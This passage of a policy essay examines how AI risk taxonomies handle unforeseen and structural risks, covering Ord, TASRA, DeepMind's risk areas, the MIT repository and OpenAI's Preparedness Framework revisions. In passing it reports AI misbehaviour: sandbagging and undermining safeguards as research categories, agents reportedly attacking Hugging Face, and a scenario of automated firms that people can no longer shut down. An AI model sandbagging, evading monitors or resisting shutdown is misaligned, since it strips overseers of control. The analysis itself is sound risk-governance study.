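In another respect, unforeseen risks are easier to study than an AI takeover, because people can count the dangers missing from old lists, while no AI takeover has happened yet. Those omissions are good evidence that current lists are incomplete, but much weaker evidence for a figure like 1 in 30, because none of them led to an existential catastrophe.

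Ord was open about how subjective his numbers were, but told Wiblin and colleagues that writing a whole book about these risks without any would have been "almost irresponsible". One reason his book gives is that some people take "highly unlikely" to mean one in four and others one in fifty. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people interpret numbers just as differently. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by describing herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

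A better defence of Ord's row for unforeseen risks is that leaving it out would treat their probability as zero. His total would fall only from about 18% to 15%, but if a budget were divided in proportion to the table, the share for unforeseen risks would fall from more than a sixth to nothing.

But this defence only works against people who add up the rows or use them to split a budget, and Narayanan and Kapoor do neither. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A government could follow that advice and still prepare for surprises, but it would find it hard to decide how much preparation to pay for without some idea of how large the danger might be. One reader of their essay also pointed out that, given the uncertainty, the risk could turn out to be high, so policies should hold up in that case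 too. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think these would probably increase the risk, which is also a judgment about the likelihood of something that has never happened.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting evidence and ignorance separately. He imagines someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for a star is 1/6, the evidence against it is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that number doesn't show that half the die is unseen.

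The same can be done with Ord's 1 in 30, using invented figures:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-studied risk | 3.3% | 96.7% | 0% |
| An unforeseen risk | 0.01% | 0.29% | 99.7% |

In both rows, the evidence for a catastrophe is a thirtieth of all the evidence, so both give a probability of 1 in 30. The second row is a more honest description of what anyone knows about unforeseen risks. A government could also see from it that new evidence could change the estimate enormously. But Lohn's method doesn't determine how much to spend in the meantime, and a budget needs a single figure for each item.

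### Searching for what is missing

The forum post *What percentage of things that could kill us all are other* uses a game to argue that a large catch-all is a reason to look for unknown risks before dealing with known ones. There are 100 possible extinction events, grouped into categories, and each turn one of them might happen. A player needs one turn to eliminate a known category, and two more to uncover a hidden one first. In the post's extreme case, 82 of the events are hidden, each in its own category. Removing all 100 then takes 264 turns, and the player spends 62% of them uncovering risks.

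That shows how much work searching would take, but not that the player should search first. In the extreme case, the player needs three turns to find and remove a hidden event but only one to remove a known event, so the known events should go first even though most of the danger is hidden. As a rough rule, searching first makes sense only if a typical hidden category holds more than three times as many events as the known category left for later.

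The effort needed to find a missing risk also depends on why it is missing. Many of the "other" scenarios in the 2020 survey were easy to uncover because respondents had already thought of them and someone only had to ask for a description. Nobody knows how many turns it would take to find a risk that no one has imagined.

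## Structural risk and the attempts at a complete taxonomy

A catch-all category shrinks when someone groups related risks from it under their own heading. Structural risk is one such heading, and it covers risks that arise from interactions among many actors and incentives, with no single person or system at fault. Many of the harms Amodei calls indirect effects seem to belong there.

### Misuse, accidents and structure

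By 2019, many writers divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, for example by spreading fake videos to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these headings draw attention to the last step before a harm, and so to a culprit or a faulty system. The chain of causes is often much longer, and governments could intervene earlier in it.

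Their historical example is the railways of 1914. European armies mobilised by rail on interlocking schedules, so governments had to decide quickly and could not mobilise halfway. On one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis in which many states were acting defensively into the First World War. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the example doesn't fit either of the usual headings, because the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

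Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend asking how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each state having weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, a state that feared losing its weapons might escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Any resulting war might not involve AI systems.

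They also ask how existing incentives affect the way people build and use AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but it had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

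Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this way of thinking to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set the avalanche off. If many people could set it off, stopping one barely reduces the risk. The remedies therefore tend to be collective, such as laws, shared norms and treaties. One of their examples of success is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The ozone hole had been a surprise, but states could negotiate once scientists had identified the cause.

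### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind, and structural risk appears in the company's 2025 plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider harms large enough to damage humanity significantly and name four risk areas:

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Covered by the plan |
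|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs an AI system to cause harm | A hostile user | Yes |
| Misalignment | A system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend | A hostile AI system | Yes |
| Mistakes | A system causes harm without realising it | The complexity of the world | No |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or systems | Incentives and culture | No |

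Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe ones unlikely. They leave out structural risks because the category is much bigger, each risk in it often needs its own approach, and developers have much less power over these risks, since dealing with them often requires new norms or institutions. They add that some technical work will still help. For example, if developers learn to train models to follow any specification, governments can regulate models using fairly loose specifications.

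This is a reasonable division of labour for a technical paper, and Shah and colleagues say that technical solutions are not enough on their own. But it fits badly with their four areas, which are meant to group risks that similar measures could address. If structural risks often need separate approaches, they don't form a group in that sense. They are mainly alike in that a developer can't do much about them alone, so in practice the heading works like a catch-all.

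Shah and colleagues describe the four areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and leave novel risks from superintelligence to future work.

Their assumptions about speed also matter for indirect effects. They think that if AI jumped in one step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. They rely on AI improving gradually as computing power and research effort grow, so that developers can test their methods along the way. But they don't assume progress will be gradual in calendar time, and they find it plausible that automated research will make it much faster. Developers might still keep up by giving AI more of the safety work, but that wouldn't help courts and schools adapt faster.

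### A definition or a remainder

Shah and colleagues define structural risk as the risk of harm from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

The Uber crash fails this test, although it was one of the original examples of why structure matters. One engineer could have prevented it by leaving the emergency braking on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could reply that another engineer under the same pressure might have turned it off in another car. Both points are right, because one person's choice can prevent a particular crash without much changing how often such crashes happen. Whether a harm counts as structural can therefore depend on whether the question is about one event or a class of events.

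The test can also include too much. If thousands of people separately use AI to spread lies, stopping any one of them changes almost nothing. The damage to public trust could then count as structural, even though each person is misusing AI.

Sam Clarke, who helped design the 2020 survey of AI researchers, tried to avoid such problems in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with Jess Whittlestone. They treat structure mainly as a perspective on any risk, including misuse and accidents, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. A better question is how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

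They still find it useful to discuss some risks together, including "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes. For example, AI could speed up dangerous areas of science, such as biotechnology, until the results reach people who want to do harm. This is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about fast progress, but it ends in deliberate misuse, so a list with separate headings for misuse and structural risk could put it under either. Clarke later commented that the term "structural risk" mostly added confusing abstraction, and that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often all three.

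Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, went the other way and tried to describe the category's contents. The paper divides structural risks into three classes:

- Existing social pressures lead to a danger from AI. For example, the custom of sharing software openly leads developers to release models whose safeguards others can remove.
- An AI system changes society, as social media algorithms may have done by increasing political polarisation.
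- The two feed each other. Distrust over autonomous weapons can lead states to build more of them, which creates more distrust.

These classes help show where to look for causes, but they don't separate structural risks from the rest. Kilian puts the use of AI to design a bioweapon in the second class, although it is a standard example of misuse. The definition includes "the dynamics that arise from the development and deployment" of advanced AI within society, which excludes very little. Kilian also says that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. That may well be true, but a category that covers most risks is not much use for organising a list of them.

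A better definition wouldn't necessarily make the individual risks easier to list. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) draws on research into complex systems, whose many connected parts adapt to one another and produce behaviour that is hard to deduce from the starting conditions. An analyst could check every AI product separately and still miss a harm that comes from using them together.

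Structural causes can also operate inside a single company, which weakens one of Google DeepMind's reasons for setting them aside. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI organisations can drift toward failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety process. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how people at NASA came to accept damage to the Shuttle's O-rings as normal before the loss of *Challenger*. Although a developer can't negotiate a treaty by itself, it can check whether its staff have begun to accept warning signs they would once have investigated.

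### Five yes-or-no questions

Another approach is to divide up the possibilities so that none is left out. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) does this for all cases in which AI technology leads to society-wide harm, using a method borrowed from engineers' fault trees. If every question has only two possible answers, and each answer leads to another question or a heading, every case must end up under some heading.

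Their questions are about the people who created the technology. A "no" assigns the harm to a type, and a "yes" leads to the next question. The last column below places one indirect effect, mass dependence on chatbots, under each type:

| Question | Type if the answer is no | When chatbot dependence would go here |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Many competing companies and volunteers built the chatbots |
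| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. "Bigger than expected" | A small team's experiment spread far beyond its test users |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. "Worse than expected" | A company aimed for a mass market and thought its users would benefit |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference | A company knew about the danger and kept selling for profit |
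| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals built the chatbots to exploit lonely people |

If the answer to all five questions is yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponization. An example would be a government building addictive chatbots to weaken a rival country.

A reader who knows the facts can apply this scheme in a minute, although *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) calls it complex. Finding out what the creators expected is harder. The users in every row suffer the same harm, so an investigator can't choose the right type from the harm alone.

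Critch and Russell illustrate Type 2 with a story close to Amodei's worries. A chatbot that advises people on stress does well in a six-month test. Its makers then release a free version, and more than half of people in their twenties become regular users. It often tells them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. The test hadn't included whole groups of friends, but now friends find they are all considering the same advice. Many leave their jobs or courses together, and unemployment rises.

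This case is hard to place among Google DeepMind's four areas. Nobody intends any harm, and there is no sign that the chatbot knows it is causing any. It isn't a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, because that requires a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm. It isn't structural either, because changing one chatbot would have prevented the problem. Critch and Russell's questions place it clearly and suggest designing systems to account for how many copies are running, since otherwise harmless advice can cause harm when a million people receive it.

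TASRA puts most of what others call structural risk in Type 1. Its main story begins with software that helps managers and gradually replaces them. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they are faster, and firms that keep human workers can't compete. Eventually a group of companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing can supply all of one another's needs, and so has no commercial reason to protect people. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies too much to shut them down easily. Other writers later called a similar process gradual disempowerment.

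Critch and Russell call Type 1 a hedge in case the other five types aren't exhaustive. Those five all depend on the creators' intentions, and a harm caused by many unconnected creators may have no single intention behind it. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for overlooking this possibility.

Their scheme has a similar problem with outside users. It assigns every case to a branch, but the branch's label doesn't always fit. Suppose a company knows that terrorists might use its model, works hard to stop them and fails. The company expected a substantial risk and intended no harm, so the questions lead to "willful indifference", which is unfair. One could instead count terrorists who adapt the model as its creators, but that wouldn't cover terrorists who use it unchanged.

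An exhaustive taxonomy also doesn't remove the unknown unknowns. If nobody has thought of a risk, its creators can't have expected it, so it will usually fall under one of the first three types. The scheme divides the catch-all among these types according to who was responsible and what they expected. This helps people decide where to look for unforeseen risks, but doesn't identify them.

### A list of known sources

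In *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a list of the main sources "that we know about", without trying to be exhaustive. If none of them occurred, people could say that, as far as they could tell, they had mostly eliminated existential risk from AI. His original list had about twenty entries, from coding errors to a lack of global coordination, and he asked readers what he had missed.

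Between June 2019 and August 2021, the list gained nine entries, growing by almost half. This growth overstates how much people had discovered, since some new entries overlapped with old ones. Dai had also warned against adding up the entries' probabilities as if they were separate, because some entries were causes or special cases of others. But several additions were serious risks in their own right, such as the use of AI for persuasion until society can no longer reason well together. Someone who had checked off every entry in early 2019 would have missed these risks.

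One entry is close to Amodei's fifth category. Dai worried that AI might speed up intellectual progress in the wrong direction, by advancing dangerous technologies more than the wisdom to use them safely. This worry is more specific than "indirect effects of rapid progress" because it includes the reason the speed is harmful. It also implies that faster progress could be safe if knowledge about safety kept up, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more optimistic models.

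A reader suggested adding "something we haven't thought of" to the list, and recommended dealing with it by looking for simple measures that would each solve several of the listed problems. A separate fix for every entry might work only for those entries, much as a statistical model can fit its data too closely and fail on new cases. The reader's example was an AI system that inspects code for harm before running it. Another reader replied that a thorough inspection might be as dangerous as running the code. The advice still seems good, though a measure that handles many known problems won't necessarily handle an unknown one.

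The list also shows that a taxonomy meant to stay open needs someone to keep updating it. Dai handed its upkeep to Daniel Kokotajlo, who later admitted that he hadn't done the thorough accounting he had planned. The last dated additions are from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

### What "Other" means in the MIT repository

The AI Risk Repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), codes who or what causes a risk as "Other" for 21% of its entries. A minor risk that appears in ten documents can count ten times in that figure. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is, so the figure doesn't measure the size of known dangers, and it can't be used to estimate undiscovered ones.

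The figure comes from coding whether a document presents a risk as the result of a decision or action by people or by an AI system. Slattery and colleagues coded 38% of risks as human and 42% as AI. The rest went under "Other", which is 21% in the paper's text and 20% in a table. One example is a statement that the complex set of tools used to develop language models could expose those models to threats. The statement doesn't specify whether people or AI systems might exploit the tools.

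The repository also codes each risk by whether it is intentional and whether it occurs before or after deployment, again with an "Other" option for each. About 8% of all risks were coded "Other" for cause, intent and timing. These make up around two fifths of the risks with no clear human or AI cause, which suggests that many of those risks were coded "Other" because their descriptions were vague rather than because they arise from real interactions between people and AI.

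The 21% excludes the vaguest entries, 136 risks that Slattery and colleagues left out because the documents gave too little information to code them. Counting these as "Other" would raise the share to about 28%. The coding is also uncertain, because only one reviewer coded each risk and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

The original search for the repository, in April 2024, produced 43 documents. Recommendations from experts and the public added 22 by March 2025 and another 9 by December 2025. Slattery and colleagues review new suggestions twice a year and promise to say so on the website if they stop.

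They have also explained the leftover category, "Other", more fully. The repository's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines it as "some other reason or ambiguous". The March 2026 paper specifically includes risks that arise from interaction between people and AI. It acknowledges that choosing either people or AI as the cause simplifies how many risks come about. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the same complaint about looking only at the last step that leads to harm.

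### Dumping grounds

People can put whatever is hard to classify into a broad category and then stop thinking about it. The sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined leftover categories in their 1999 book *Sorting Things Out*. One of their main subjects was the International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to record causes of death. It contains many headings for conditions "not elsewhere classified".

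Officials record some deaths under ill-defined causes, such as old age, because nobody established what the person died of. When these make up a large share of all deaths, researchers treat that as a sign of poor data, since the deaths are missing from the totals for the diseases responsible. Suppose heart disease causes 40% of deaths, but officials record a quarter of deaths from every disease as ill-defined. The statistics will show heart disease at 30%. If better training cuts the ill-defined share to 5%, the figure rises to 38%, and heart disease seems to be growing more common although the country's health has not changed.

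The same could happen with AI. If a regulator recorded delusions linked to chatbots under "other", the number of cases could grow for years without appearing in any total that anyone watches. Problems could also go unnoticed if every developer put difficult cases under "structural risk" and then declared that category out of scope.

But abolishing leftover categories wouldn't solve this. A doctor who wants to avoid an ill-defined cause of death can write "heart failure", which sounds specific but doesn't identify the disease that damaged the heart. Researchers call entries like this garbage codes, and often have to reassign the deaths to more likely causes. A taxonomy can also cover every case and still be uninformative. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting AI harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month.

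More usefully, the disease classification separates "other specified" conditions from "unspecified" ones. A death is "other specified" if the disease is known but has no code of its own, and "unspecified" if the records are too poor to identify the disease. Many "other specified" deaths are a reason to create a new code, while many "unspecified" ones are a reason to investigate deaths more carefully. The MIT repository could divide its "Other" category in the same way, separating interactions between people and AI from vague descriptions.

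To build their list of domains, Slattery and colleagues started with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, tried to fit the published risks into it, and used the ones left over to decide what to add. The risks that most often didn't fit concerned AI safety failures, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance among AI developers. The repository now has headings for all of these, including two for structural problems, "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure".

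## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and unknown categories of risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 is a policy on how the company tests models for catastrophic risks and when it will hold a model back. It gives one team the job of sorting through the leftover category of risks, which makes it more likely that someone will do it.

### The promise to look for unknown unknowns

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without human help. OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to "continually run a process for identification and analysis" of unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerged.

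OpenAI's Preparedness team was to watch for these unknown unknowns and argue for new categories. It would send a monthly report to company leaders, the board and a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company. The advisory group would assess any proposed change, and the chief executive or a delegate would make the decision, which the board could overrule.

OpenAI also published a sample scorecard, in which "Unknown Unknowns" had its own row, rated "Low" both before and after safeguards. The ratings were only illustrative, but that row would be hard to fill in honestly. OpenAI sketched tests that could justify the rating for each named category, such as whether a model could write a phishing email that fooled employees, but it sketched none for unknown unknowns. A "Low" there could only mean that the team had looked and found nothing, and nobody can show that a safeguard has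 reduced a risk that nobody has identified.

Aleksander Madry, who led the team, repeated the promise in a statement on a US Senate website, writing that the process would let the company detect new risks rapidly. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes one public product of this work, a competition for ideas about unusual but plausible dangers. The ten best entries each earned $25,000 in credit for using OpenAI's models. Like the open question in the 2020 survey of AI researchers, a competition can uncover worries that people already have but haven't published. But OpenAI announced this one as a challenge to prevent catastrophic misuse, which left little room for harms that can occur without misuse.

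Madry didn't expect to find every risk this way. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he argued that clever people in a room will never think of some of the unknown unknowns, so the company has to release models carefully and learn from how people use them. Critch and Russell's stress-advice chatbot supports his argument, since its harm appeared only after its release.

Learning about risks by releasing a model has two drawbacks, though. The public encounters a new danger at the same time as the company does, and the company sees mainly what happens in its own products. OpenAI might learn from its records that many users talk to a chatbot every night, but not that one country's submarines had become easier for another to find.

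### Five tests for a tracked risk

In April 2025, OpenAI published a second version. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
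- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or by that kind of attacker, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

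OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents these tests as a way to choose which risks the company should prepare for in advance. That helps explain the last test, because a company can often deal with a slow, reversible harm after it appears.

The tests changed the list considerably:

| Category in December 2023 | What happened to it in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Still tracked |
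| Chemical and biological threats | Still tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Moved to "Research Categories" |
| Persuasion | Removed from the framework |
| Model autonomy | Split: AI self-improvement tracked, two other parts moved to "Research Categories" |
| Unknown unknowns | No longer mentioned |

OpenAI didn't announce the last of these changes. Its change log lists twelve items, including a lower priority for safety drills, but doesn't mention the search for unknown categories. The company still promises to review its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something important, and to review the whole framework at least once a year. It also consults outside researchers, industry bodies and governments. OpenAI can therefore still add a category, but the 2025 version drops the monthly report and doesn't specifically assign anyone to look for new categories.

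OpenAI's premise also changed between 2023, when it expected to have to expand the list, and 2025, when it wrote that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. The two statements are compatible, because a limited number can still be larger than the number on the list.

The Research Categories are for capabilities that don't pass the five tests but might contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to study them and develop ways to measure them. Two of the five Research Categories had no heading of their own in 2023: sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use, and undermining safeguards. The list has grown, but Research Categories cover risks that OpenAI has already identified and doesn't yet fully understand, and both additions concern models that misbehave.

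Persuasion was the most social of the original categories, and its removal got the most attention. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had used persuasion as its first worked example of how the policy would hold back a release. It now said that persuasion didn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would rely on its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion had failed to meet. Difficulty in measuring persuasion probably isn't the whole explanation, because the 2023 version had sketched eight tests for it.

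Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic had a halfway category similar to OpenAI's in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten. That category listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate before deciding on a formal threshold. Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI says Meta's policy partly informed its five tests, and that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. If one company's tests exclude a harm, other companies that adopt them will probably exclude it too.

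### A nuclear surprise and a loss of purpose

Suppose an AI system helps a government invent a sensor that can find submarines anywhere in the ocean, which weakens nuclear deterrence as Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared. Now suppose that AI does most work better than people can, and much of the population comes to feel useless. OpenAI has not published an assessment of either case, but its definitions suggest these results:

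| Test | The submarine sensor | Widespread loss of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Probably pass |
| Measurable | Fail | Fail |
| Severe | Pass | Only if it causes deaths, grave injuries or enormous economic damage |
| Net new | Pass | Pass, because of the scale |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass, if it leads to nuclear war | Fail, if people can recover |

The sensor fails only because OpenAI could not measure the danger in a model. It could test whether a model is good at physics and signal processing, but the same skills help with medical scanners and earthquake detection. Whether the sensor leads to war depends on factors outside the model, including how many submarines each country has, what other weapons it can rely on and what its leaders believe about their rivals.

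The Research Category for nuclear and radiological threats doesn't cover the sensor either, because it concerns models that help someone develop or obtain a weapon, and in this case every country already has its weapons. OpenAI could create another Research Category for inventions that weaken deterrence, since these categories can include dangers that nobody can yet measure rigorously. But it would have to decide that the subject was worth its researchers' time.

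Loss of purpose is harder to fit into the framework. OpenAI could measure how many jobs a model can do, but that would be little help in predicting whether people will find something else to live for. Feeling useless isn't in itself a severe harm under OpenAI's definition, although its consequences could be. To take invented numbers, if 100 million people lost their sense of purpose and this caused one extra death a year for every 10,000 of them, the resulting 10,000 deaths a year would be enough to meet the definition.

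Whether the harm passes the last test then depends on how hopeful the assessor is. It fails if Amodei's hopes about human purpose are right, because it is then slow and reversible, but it might pass if he is wrong and people never recover. Nobody can know whether he is right until many people have experienced the harm.

### Why slow and diffuse harms drop out

OpenAI designed the framework to determine, before each release, whether a model can do something so dangerous that it needs stronger safeguards first. This approach suits bioweapons well because the company can test how much help a model gives a novice, set a threshold, and then restrict who can use the model or train it to refuse.

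There is usually no good place to set a threshold for a slow harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loss of purpose becomes severe once AI can do 60% of the work people take pride in, and that each new model adds 3 percentage points. The twentieth model reaches the threshold, but it is hardly more dangerous than the nineteenth, and withholding it would still leave AI able to do 57% of that work.

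OpenAI's "net new" test partly addresses this problem because it compares a model with the tools of about 2021 rather than with the previous model. If the baseline moved with every release, a danger could grow indefinitely without any one model adding much. With a fixed baseline, a gradual harm can still count as new, provided it passes the other four tests.

The available safeguards are also poorly suited to diffuse harms. OpenAI's main protections against misuse are refusing dangerous requests, monitoring users and limiting access to people it trusts. No single request causes a loss of purpose, so there is nothing for the model to refuse. If OpenAI tracked this risk and found that a model had crossed the threshold, the framework would offer it few useful responses short of withholding the model. This is a reasonable argument for keeping such harms out of release tests, but not for excluding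 them from all of the company's work. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason for leaving structural risks out of its technical plan.

One tracked category, AI self-improvement, comes close to covering unforeseen effects of rapid progress. OpenAI tracks it partly because a sudden acceleration "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". One sign of the "Critical" level is that models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. OpenAI says that at that level, new risks might emerge faster than its staff could identify them. Its policy is then to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

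Here OpenAI measures the speed that might produce unknown harms, so it doesn't have to describe the harms. The same approach could work elsewhere, for example with a threshold for how much AI has sped up weapons research. But OpenAI measures only the speed of AI research, and a model that has stopped improving could still produce the sensor. The safeguards also apply only to the model and the company, so they would do little for people whose lives were changing too fast.

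### The rewrite after August 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), said only that the company would "evolve" the framework. The new version would combine monitoring, alignment and security measures, and apply them during training as well as after release.

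OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the current framework, but the announcement extends the safeguards to more stages of a model's development rather than to more kinds of harm. The new monitoring system, for instance, looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If OpenAI can devote that much computing power to detecting known kinds of misbehaviour, it could presumably also employ a few people to look for unknown kinds of harm.

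In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a "Critical" level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 update as its framework. The revision was apparently late even for a danger that OpenAI had tracked since 2023.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards, monitoring and incident response. OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026, so the version in force still had no category for unforeseen risks and no stated process for finding them.

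In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It currently covers four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The last is similar to persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its Preparedness Framework thirteen months earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no severity levels for it. The company thinks monitoring after release may work better for this risk than testing beforehand.

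The new document doesn't restore the search for unknown unknowns. It limits systemic risk to "foreseeable and material risks" of severe harm. Its threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage is lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but the harm must come from a single incident. The 10,000 deaths a year in the earlier example would not meet this threshold, because they would happen separately in thousands of homes.

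Seven people or groups may propose changes to this document, including the head of Preparedness, the general counsel and the Safety Advisory Group. Any of them could propose adding a new category of risk, but permission to do so doesn't oblige them to look for one. The legal department oversees the process, and lawyers deciding which updates the law requires may have little reason to add a risk that the law doesn't mention.

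The incident response plan is more open, covering many types of safety incident and allowing reports from employees, users, regulators or the press. OpenAI could learn of a surprising harm this way if it looked like an incident. But an indirect harm may have no particular event to report, which is the same difficulty Chin has with geopolitical conflict.

### Who owns what cannot be measured

Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) that the Preparedness Framework covers only "specific named and measurable things". A danger has to meet all five criteria, so one that is plausible, severe, new and irreversible still goes untracked if nobody can build a good test for it, as with the submarine sensor. Usually nobody is then responsible for the danger, since no team must report on it and no release depends on it.

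It is unclear whether the Preparedness team, which was originally responsible for looking for unknown categories of risk, still exists. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied this. Either way, the 2025 policy had already stopped naming a team to do this work.

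The case for measurable thresholds is still strong. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company ran a particular test it promised to run than whether it stayed alert as promised. Separate categories also let companies address each risk with its own remedy. OpenAI argued in 2023 that safeguards aimed at one kind of danger reduce the need for broader and more disruptive measures, such as withholding a whole model because one of its capabilities is dangerous.

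OpenAI's response to Astra shows that a threshold can force a company to act. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that the model might have critical cyber capabilities and then required monitoring whenever anyone ran it with tools. Eleven days later, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still on hold because they didn't meet the new security standard. A row marked "Unknown Unknowns: Low" probably would not have had the same effect.

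A threshold can also be set without naming a specific harm. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how much more intelligent AI systems may become than people. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. RBC-Ukraine, in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), reported that the company suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score.

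Limiting AI systems' general ability could reduce dangers that nobody has listed, because that ability is their source. But the first safeguard OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate is monitoring of their systems' behaviour, and a perfectly monitored system could still invent a submarine sensor for a government that asked for one.

The better reply to Mowshowitz is that a company can use strict tests to decide which models to hold back and still look for dangers that don't meet those tests. OpenAI's 2023 policy separated these tasks. It set thresholds for the named categories, but the search for unknown ones needed only people with time to look and someone to report to. The 2025 version kept the strict tests but made the search for unknown categories much vaguer.

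OpenAI's 2023 promise to search for unknown categories of risk was easy to make, and restoring the search would guarantee little, since a team could report every month that it had found nothing. But outsiders could judge the search without measuring the unknown risks if OpenAI named the person responsible, published the new categories its staff considered, and said which of the five tests each rejected category failed. It has not identified the failed test even for persuasion, which it had already named, tested for and used as an example.

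## Open-ended risk clauses in European and Californian law

A law can make companies look for unlisted risks even if their own policies don't. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act includes such a search. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 with an open-ended category of harm, but the governor vetoed it. The law California adopted a year later has a closed list of harms.

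### Systemic risk in the AI Act

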